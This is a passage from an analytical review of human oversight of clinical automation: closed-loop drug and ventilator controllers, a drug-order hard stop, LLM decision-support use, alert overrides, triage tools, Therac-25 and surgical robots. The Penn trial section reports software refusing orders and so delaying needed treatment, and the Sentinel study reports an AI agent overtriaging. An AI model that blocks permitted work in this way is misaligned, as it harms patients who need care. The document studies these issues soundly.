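The controllers clearly kept blood pressure closer to the target, but it is much less certain that patients were better off. The interval for major adverse events includes both a large reduction and a tripling, and no trial found a significant difference in time spent in intensive care. Most of the trials lasted a few hours. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a larger 2026 review of eight trials and 640 patients, in which Chiou and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but many of those patients came from obstetric trials.

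Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues did not collect data on overrides or takeovers. The trials compared manual control with a controller plus whatever its supervisors did, so without those data, readers cannot tell whether a controller's good results came from the machine alone or partly from clinicians correcting it, perhaps several times an hour.

In one of the six trials, staff had to approve or reject some large dose changes. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, treated 39 patients whose blood pressure had fallen dangerously because of an infection. For 19 of them, a controller adjusted the norepinephrine rate by up to 20% every seven minutes. An alarm sounded if the drug was running at more than 1 mg an hour and two consecutive changes would alter the rate by more than 40%. A member of the medical team then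 had to assess the patient and accept or reject the change. The intensive care doctor could also take over at any time.

The controller makes small changes freely and a person checks the large ones, which is a sensible division of authority. The median time on norepinephrine was 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. Seven patients in each group died within 28 days. The unit had no protocol for nurses to reduce the drug, so some of the improvement may have come just from reassessing the dose every seven minutes, which a nurse could not realistically do.

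The paper doesn't report how often the alarm sounded, how long staff took to respond, what the pump did in the meantime or how many changes staff rejected. These data would have been the best available evidence on holds in intensive care, and the researchers could probably have extracted them from the computer's records.

In the same trial, the controller measured blood pressure every ten seconds and acted on the median of 42 readings. Using the median removes brief errors, such as those from flushing the catheter or taking a blood sample, but not a lasting error from a badly placed sensor. It also delays the response to a real collapse, because the median doesn't fall until about half the readings are low. If each seven-minute set of readings is separate, the controller could take three and a half to ten and a half minutes to react, and a clinician at the bedside would have to take over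 long before that.

A newer controller worked much faster and needed no overrides. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* (Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in 12 patients during abdominal surgery. It kept systolic pressure (the peak pressure with each beat) within 10% of the target 92% of the time. The team had connected a second norepinephrine pump in case the controller failed, but never used it.

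With only 12 patients, the true share of operations that need an override could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The circumstances also discouraged intervention, because an investigator was always present to supervise the controller and the study didn't allow the anaesthetists to give other doses of blood-pressure drugs.

The marked difference from the fluid controllers is plausibly due to how each system gets its readings. An arterial catheter measures blood pressure directly, whereas an irregular heart rhythm can invalidate the reading that fluid controllers depend on.

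The norepinephrine controller also changed the rate almost five times a minute, or more than 1,100 times in a four-hour operation. No anaesthetist could approve each change, so human control of such a device has to consist of limits set beforehand and the power to take over.

### Ventilators that adjust themselves

The largest trial of a closed-loop device in this field tested a ventilator. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and manual adjustment in 1,201 patients at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Treatment began within an hour of the patient going on the ventilator. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and breathing without the machine.

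The medians were 16.7 days with automatic control and 16.3 days with manual control, not a significant difference. Severe lack of oxygen was less common in the automatic group, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Automation therefore did about as well as staff who followed a careful protocol.

Automatic systems for taking patients off ventilators may do better than ordinary care. In a meta-analysis of 62 trials with about 5,000 patients, summarised by NEJM Clinician, adults treated with these systems spent an average of 1.7 fewer days on the ventilator.

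*ACTiVE*, an appraisal of Sinnige and colleagues' trial published on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, notes that clinicians could override the ventilator's preset targets at any time. Patients in the automatic group spent a median of 96% of their hours on the assigned mode, which leaves about three hours off it for someone ventilated for three days. This figure does not show how often clinicians changed the targets while the automatic mode was running, or why they turned it off.

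A much smaller study does give reasons. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, followed 100 patients on an earlier version of the same system for a total of 392 days. The ventilator had separate automatic functions for breathing, for oxygen and for the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, so staff could turn off one and leave the others running. They recorded every case:

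| Why staff took over | Function they turned off | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Poor signal from the oxygen sensor | Oxygen and pressure | 7 |
| Severe build-up of acid in the blood | Breathing | 2 |
| Clinical reasons for setting the pressure by hand | Pressure | 3 |
| Too much oxygen in the blood | Oxygen | 1 |

As with the fluid controller, sensors were the most common problem. Five of the seven patients with a poor signal were in shock, which reduces blood flow to the skin, where the sensor takes its reading. For the two patients with acid build-up, the ventilator used the carbon dioxide level in exhaled air, which was much lower than the level in their blood. Altogether, nine of the 13 takeovers involved a measurement that did not reflect the patient's condition.

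The sickest patients are the most likely to produce bad signals, so in emergency care a controller may have to hand control to staff just when they are busiest. For the same reason, a hospital can't estimate its workload from takeovers among stable patients.

Some takeovers were mandatory because the study's protocol required staff to turn off the relevant function when a patient crossed certain limits, such as an oxygen saturation below 85% for more than a minute. The full system ran 95% of the time, and no patient needed a different mode for medical reasons. At least one of the paper's authors worked for the ventilator's manufacturer.

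Automation greatly reduces how often clinicians need to adjust a ventilator. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, clinicians made a median of two manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automatic system, compared with 17 without it. But a nurse who adjusts a ventilator once a day instead of every three hours has to make a point of checking the patient, because the adjustments no longer prompt regular checks.

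### When the computer blocks the doctor

In all of these trials, a person could overrule a machine. In a trial that Strom's group published in 2010, hospital software instead blocked a doctor's order, and the doctor had to overcome the block.

The drugs were the blood thinner warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia to a "nearly hard stop" or to standard practice. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, the nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Standard practice relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

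The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a recorded treatment delay | 4 | None reported |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were about an eighth as high with the nearly hard stop, a very large effect for a computer warning. The same group's earlier alert, which only required a reason, had made no detectable difference, so inconvenience seems to change behaviour much more than asking for an explanation does.

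But the university's review board ended the trial after only about six months because four patients who needed treatment immediately had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first refused to approve the study because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

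The four known delays amount to about 2% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 5%). The block stopped about 44 more orders per 100 alerts than standard practice did, or roughly 21 extra orders for each known delay. Whether that was worthwhile might depend on how many of those orders would have caused serious bleeding, which cannot be determined from the main result because it is a count of orders.

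A more serious flaw is that the definition of a desired response would count a doctor who gave up on an order the patient needed as a success. Some patients do need both drugs. Penn Medicine gives people with HIV as an example and says about 300 patients a year receive the combination.

This trial is the closest any patient trial has come to testing a machine that refuses an instruction. It supports the concern that a refusal can do harm even when the machine is usually right, because the few patients it is wrong about may also be the ones who can't wait. The trial does not show that every block is dangerous. A block that can be lifted quickly, for example by a pharmacist who answers at once and can release a first dose, might keep much of the benefit. Penn Medicine describes a similar later system, in which a pharmacist calls when a clinician orders both drugs and decides whether the prescription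 should change.

### When doctors stop opening the tool

Human supervision can also fade without anyone deciding to overrule the system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week trial of SHAKED, which uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments in an emergency department. The underlying paper, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system in the emergency department*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

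The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

If the odds fall by 28% an hour, a doctor with an even chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but the time of day and the number of patients waiting also change during a shift. The drop over the four weeks needs a separate explanation, such as the novelty wearing off, because a doctor is no more tired at the start of a shift in the fourth week than in the first.

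The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests they opened it when they expected it to be worth the time.

The tool made no measurable difference to patient flow. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. In July 2026, Technion UK had reported the developers' claim that the tool cut admission time by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The two accounts cover different periods and partly different measures, but the trial is more reliable because it had a comparison group.

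SHAKED only gives advice, so ignoring it leaves the patient with ordinary care. The same habit would be more serious with a controller that acts by itself, because no one could tell from the log that supervision had lapsed. A hospital that tests how quickly doctors answer a hold should therefore include the last hours of a night shift, several weeks after introducing the system.

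## Routine care and accidents: what records and staff accounts show

Patient trials last weeks or months, and the clinicians in them know that researchers are watching. Hospital software continues to record warnings and clinicians' responses after trials end. Most of the disagreements in its logs concern drug orders, where the software issues a warning and the clinician decides what to do, so they are only indirect evidence about an anaesthetist stopping a machine. Unlike accident reports, the logs include every warning, even those that clinicians accept, so they can be used to calculate how often clinicians override warnings.

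### How often clinicians dismiss a warning

Override rates differ so much between hospitals that an average means little. For drug interaction warnings, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a range of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million warnings at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95%. Those hospitals produced 323 warnings for every 100 inpatient drug orders, too many for most people to keep reading. In another Saudi sample, described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, emergency physicians overrode only 22%.

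It would be natural to expect doctors to dismiss more warnings when the patient is sicker. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found the opposite in an academic emergency department, where doctors overrode 64% of 102,887 warnings:

| Severity of the patient's condition | Warnings | Share that doctors overrode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 1,597 | 57% |
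| 2 | 8,985 | 60% |
| 3 | 45,759 | 62% |
| 4 | 41,171 | 66% |
| 5 (least severe) | 5,375 | 69% |

The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the doctor's seniority. Doctors may read more carefully when the patient is in danger, or the drugs that very sick patients need may set off more serious warnings. Urgency alone doesn't seem to make doctors dismiss every warning.

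Clinicians click through pop-up warnings quickly. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 warnings a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds each. That is long enough to recognise a familiar warning but not to look anything up.

### Were the overrides right?

A high override rate can mean that doctors are careless or that the warnings are useless, and reviewers have to read the patients' charts to tell which. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that had done this and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the study and the type of warning.

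The most informative figures for intensive care come from a 2018 study by Wong and colleagues, who reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 82% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The sixfold difference suggests that the reviewers could tell riskier overrides from safer ones, though they may also have been quicker to call an override inappropriate when the patient was frail and likely to come to harm anyway.

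As with boluses stopped at random, a high share of correct overrides does not by itself show skill. The 82% success rate depends heavily on the quality of the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 warnings (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed them all without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose warnings that doctors often override, so the share of relevant warnings overall is probably higher.

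### What an interruption does to the doctor's other work

A hold notifies someone who is usually busy with something else. Westbrook and colleagues (2018) followed 36 emergency physicians in an Australian hospital for 120 hours and checked the drug orders they wrote. The physicians were interrupted 9.4 times an hour while prescribing. Their error rate was 2.8 times as high when they were interrupted (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5) and 1.9 times as high when they were doing two things at once.

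The count of 208 errors in 239 orders was based on a broad definition that included incomplete orders as well as wrong doses. Interruptions also cluster at busy times, when doctors might make more mistakes anyway. The confidence interval is wide, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large.

An earlier study by the same group, published in 2010, found that emergency doctors did not return to 18.5% of interrupted tasks before the observers left at the end of a session, though they may have finished some later. If a controller sent a consultant 20 hold requests in a day and half of them interrupted another task, about two of those ten tasks would remain unfinished at that rate. If one was an antibiotic order for another patient, the controller's log would not show the resulting harm.

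### A triage tool that nurses are free to ignore

Unlike drug warnings, which only flag a possible problem, triage software proposes an answer that can be compared with the nurse's. Triage is one of the few decisions in urgent care that software already influences on a large scale. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that a triage nurse has three to five minutes for each patient.

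Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied such a tool at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. The tool uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of three outcomes: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery, and ordinary admission. It converts these risks into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and shows the nurse its reasons in plain language within seconds. The nurse then assigns the level she thinks is right.

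The study compared 180 days before the tool arrived with 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Median time in the department | 311 min | 292 min |

Nurses used the vague middle category less and sent more people to the fast track for minor problems. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes to the tool. This is a before-and-after comparison with start dates between 2021 and 2023. Emergency departments were changing for many other reasons in that period, and adjustment can't remove all of those effects. Levin and colleagues, who include employees of the tool's vendor, used the same data to estimate the tool's financial value.

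Among individual nurses, those who usually agreed with the tool generally outperformed the tool alone, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), which quotes the paper at length. A nurse who always agreed would have matched the tool exactly, so these nurses' overrides must have improved their results. Nurses who seldom agreed did worse, on average, than they would have by always following the tool.

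Overriding the tool therefore helped when some nurses did it and did harm when others did. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when the tool was right, in which case telling the second group to agree more often would have limited benefit. They also didn't follow patients beyond the emergency department, so it isn't known whether any recovered better.

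Adding human judgment to a model doesn't always improve its predictions. In a study by Nover and colleagues (2025), summarised by epocrates, nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. They were right 81.6% of the time and a computer model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. But admission is a narrower question than urgency, and nurses have less reason to think about it.

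### Who was right when they disagreed?

Researchers can check later whether a patient was admitted, but they usually have no way to confirm how urgent the case was. Most studies therefore treat the clinician's opinion as the correct answer, as Gricourt and colleagues did with the anaesthetists' refusals.

Nurses on a Mayo Clinic telephone service follow a computer protocol that is cautious by design, and they can ask an emergency physician for a second opinion. Fogelson, Russi and colleagues (2026) analysed 15,196 of these consultations in *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*. The physicians kept the computer's advice in 56% of cases, made it less urgent in 34% and made it more urgent in 10%.

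Of the patients whose advice the physicians made less urgent, 32% went to an emergency department within 72 hours anyway, and most of them went home again. By the study's figures, about 2.5% of everyone given less urgent advice were admitted, kept for observation or transferred, compared with about 7% both of patients whose advice the physicians left alone and of those whose advice they made more urgent. This suggests that the physicians could recognise lower-risk patients, but people told to stay at home also have fewer chances to be admitted. The study did not measure deaths or missed diagnoses, and a patient who had a heart attack and went to another health system would not appear in it. Nurses also chose which calls to refer, so the 44% rate of disagreement doesn't apply to the service's more than 400,000 other calls a year.

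In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) instead asked new doctors to judge the disagreements. Their AI agent, Sentinel, reads measurements that chronically ill patients take at home, such as blood pressure and oxygen level, searches the patient's records and assigns one of four urgency levels. The highest calls for somebody to contact the patient within an hour. Six clinicians rated the same 500 readings, three to each reading, and at least two of the three agreed on 467.

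Sentinel chose a higher level than the majority in 105 cases and a lower one in 38. In 17 cases it was higher by at least two levels, for example "urgent" where the majority had said "not an issue". Two other physicians re-rated these 17, first separately and then together:

| Verdict on Sentinel's rating | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified: at least as urgent as Sentinel said | 7 | 11 | 11 |
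| Debatable: between the two ratings | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| True overtriage: the majority was right | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All 17 would have counted as serious false alarms if the original majority had been the standard. Two doctors who reviewed them again did not agree with that in any of them. The majority had rated nine "not an issue", a rating neither doctor gave to any of the 17.

This does not show that Sentinel is usually right in a dispute. The 17 cases are 12% of the 143 disagreements, and in all of them Sentinel was more cautious than the clinicians. Nobody re-examined the 38 in which it was less cautious, which are the most likely to hurt a patient. Even among cases like the 17, the true rate of overtriage could be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. "Debatable" means that the physicians thought Sentinel had rated the case too high and the majority had rated it too low.

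The two physicians could also read Sentinel's full reasoning before they decided, which may have influenced them. The paper's authors are all affiliated with AnsibleHealth, which developed the agent. In a fairer test, the physicians would not know which rating came from the machine, and the cases would include disagreements of both kinds.

The study does show convincingly that clinicians' judgment is an inconsistent standard. Two clinicians rating the same reading chose the same level only 60% of the time, and a clinician who saw the same reading again repeated the earlier rating only 76% of the time. Sentinel also had access to more of each patient's record than the six clinicians, who worked from a prepared summary. An override log that marks every refusal as the machine's error will therefore be wrong in many cases. Hospitals could reduce these mistakes by asking a second clinician, who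 doesn't know which judgment was the machine's, to review a random sample of disputes.

### Therac-25: a pause that one key could end

The best-documented case of people overriding a machine's own stop involves the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

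The machine could stop itself in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. She could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused after five seconds and the screen showed that the patient had received no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed. The same thing kept happening, and she pressed P three more times before the machine suspended treatment. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal single treatment.

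At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the following March, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, noticed the mistake and corrected it within a few seconds. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54". The screen showed that the patient had received only 6 of 202 units, so she pressed P. He had already received an enormous dose, and the second one hit him as he tried to get off the table. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she couldn't see or hear him. He died five months later.

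The operators acted sensibly on what they knew. The manual didn't explain the malfunction numbers. Pauses were common and nearly always harmless, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. The Tyler operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In terms of the pause condition, her experience gave her reason to believe that p, the chance that resuming was wrong, was close to zero.

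The screen made things worse because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors that supplied its reading, so they registered too little radiation. A person deciding whether to resume after a stop therefore needs at least one piece of information that the fault can't have corrupted. A working intercom would have been enough to provide it in Tyler.

Poor records then delayed the discovery of the cause. AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses, although Hamilton had reported its accident months earlier. The machine went back into use and fatally overdosed a second patient within days. The hospital's physicist and the operator found the cause by practising the edit until they could do it fast enough to trigger the fault, which appeared only when the operator finished within about eight seconds. A log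 of keystrokes and their times would probably have helped investigators find this after the first accident, and Leveson and Turner recommend designing such audit trails into software from the start.

AECL's eventual corrections turned any dose-related stop into a full suspend, which required the operator to re-enter all the settings. Making treatment hard to resume is a safe precaution in radiotherapy, where a ten-minute delay does almost no harm. A norepinephrine pump, by contrast, needs to be easy to restart.

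### When a surgical robot stops in the middle of an operation

Faults on surgical robots differ in a similar way. On the da Vinci, the robot in most published reports, staff can clear some faults with a button and carry on, while others require a restart. Event reports are useful here because they show what the team did after the arms came to rest, whereas stop categories describe only how the arms stop.

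Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports on robotic surgery that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. They included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, not all of them caused by the robot. The team interrupted the operation in 1,104 cases (10.4%):

| What the team did | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Restarted the robot | 3.1% |
| Converted to surgery without the robot | 7.3% |
| Rescheduled the operation | 2.5% |

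The shares add up to more than 10.4% because some teams did more than one of these, such as restarting the robot and then giving up on it.

The table's 7% figure for conversions is a share of reports, not of robotic operations. A rate per operation can be calculated from Lavery and colleagues (2008), who found 34 critical failures in 8,240 robotic prostate operations at 11 institutions. Surgeons cancelled 24 of these operations before they began and converted ten during surgery, a conversion rate of about one in 800. The surgeons were experienced and performed one type of planned operation, so the rate could well be higher elsewhere. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that reports of injuries, deaths and conversions were about twice as common, per operation, in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology.

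In an emergency, the most important figure is the time between the robot stopping and the surgeon regaining control of the bleeding. These totals count the interruptions but not their length. A five-minute restart is a nuisance during a routine prostate operation but could be fatal if an artery is open. Hospitals could easily collect these times, because the robot logs faults and restarts to the second.

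### Do staff feel able to refuse?

A nurse who has the right to overrule a computer may still not feel free to do so. DistilINFO's *When Nurses Override AI to Save Lives* describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. An elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, which meant her kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, until a nearby physician ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

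The software had only given advice, but the hospital's protocol turned that advice into an instruction, so Hart was disobeying a colleague rather than a computer. A stop button would not have helped him, because he needed someone with authority who was close enough to listen.

At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, a story with the opposite moral helped persuade nurses to accept a triage tool. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that a nurse disagreed with the tool about how sick a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. Both stories were told because they were striking, so they aren't evidence of whether the person or the tool is usually right.

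In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a US union. About a quarter said that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's interest. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% were not allowed to. Getting permission can take time that a patient in an emergency doesn't have. The union is critical of AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

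Fear of blame matters as well as formal permission. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* is a 2025 survey at nine Shanghai emergency departments that already had an AI triage system. It linked psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished, to nurses' willingness to use the system. The survey measured nurses' intentions and did not test whether they overrode the system when they should have.

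False alarms also make nurses less willing to object. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told DistilINFO's source that about half the alerts from central monitoring are false, yet hospital policy requires a bedside nurse to check every one. A nurse in that position has no time to dispute the alerts, and complying is quicker.

Legal protection for staff who override AI systems is uneven. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but it has no specific rule against disciplining a nurse who does. In the United States, a Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. This makes clinicians answerable for the result but does not guarantee them the time or authority to disagree.

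Local promises can directly address nurses' fear of blame, which the laws do not. Before UMass Memorial expanded its tool, managers assured the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding it. The assurance would be stronger if it also covered a nurse who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong, like the one whose patient had the seizure, because protecting only correct decisions does little to help someone who has three minutes to decide.

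### Oversight after the software goes live

Someone also has to look at the overrides afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

The finding does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A study may not mention a committee that meets every month, particularly if the study is about the software's accuracy. Twelve studies is also a small sample. If it were random, as many as 22% of such studies could report formal oversight and the review might still find none.

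The gap is still worrying, because many of the problems in these records show up only when somebody adds up the cases. One nurse can't tell that her colleagues do worse than the tool when they overrule it, and the operator in Tyler couldn't have known about Hamilton. A hospital that reviewed even 20 randomly chosen overrides and 20 unquestioned actions a month would have 480 judged cases after a year. That is more than the 382 warnings in the emergency department study, and it would include errors that both the clinician and the machine had missed.
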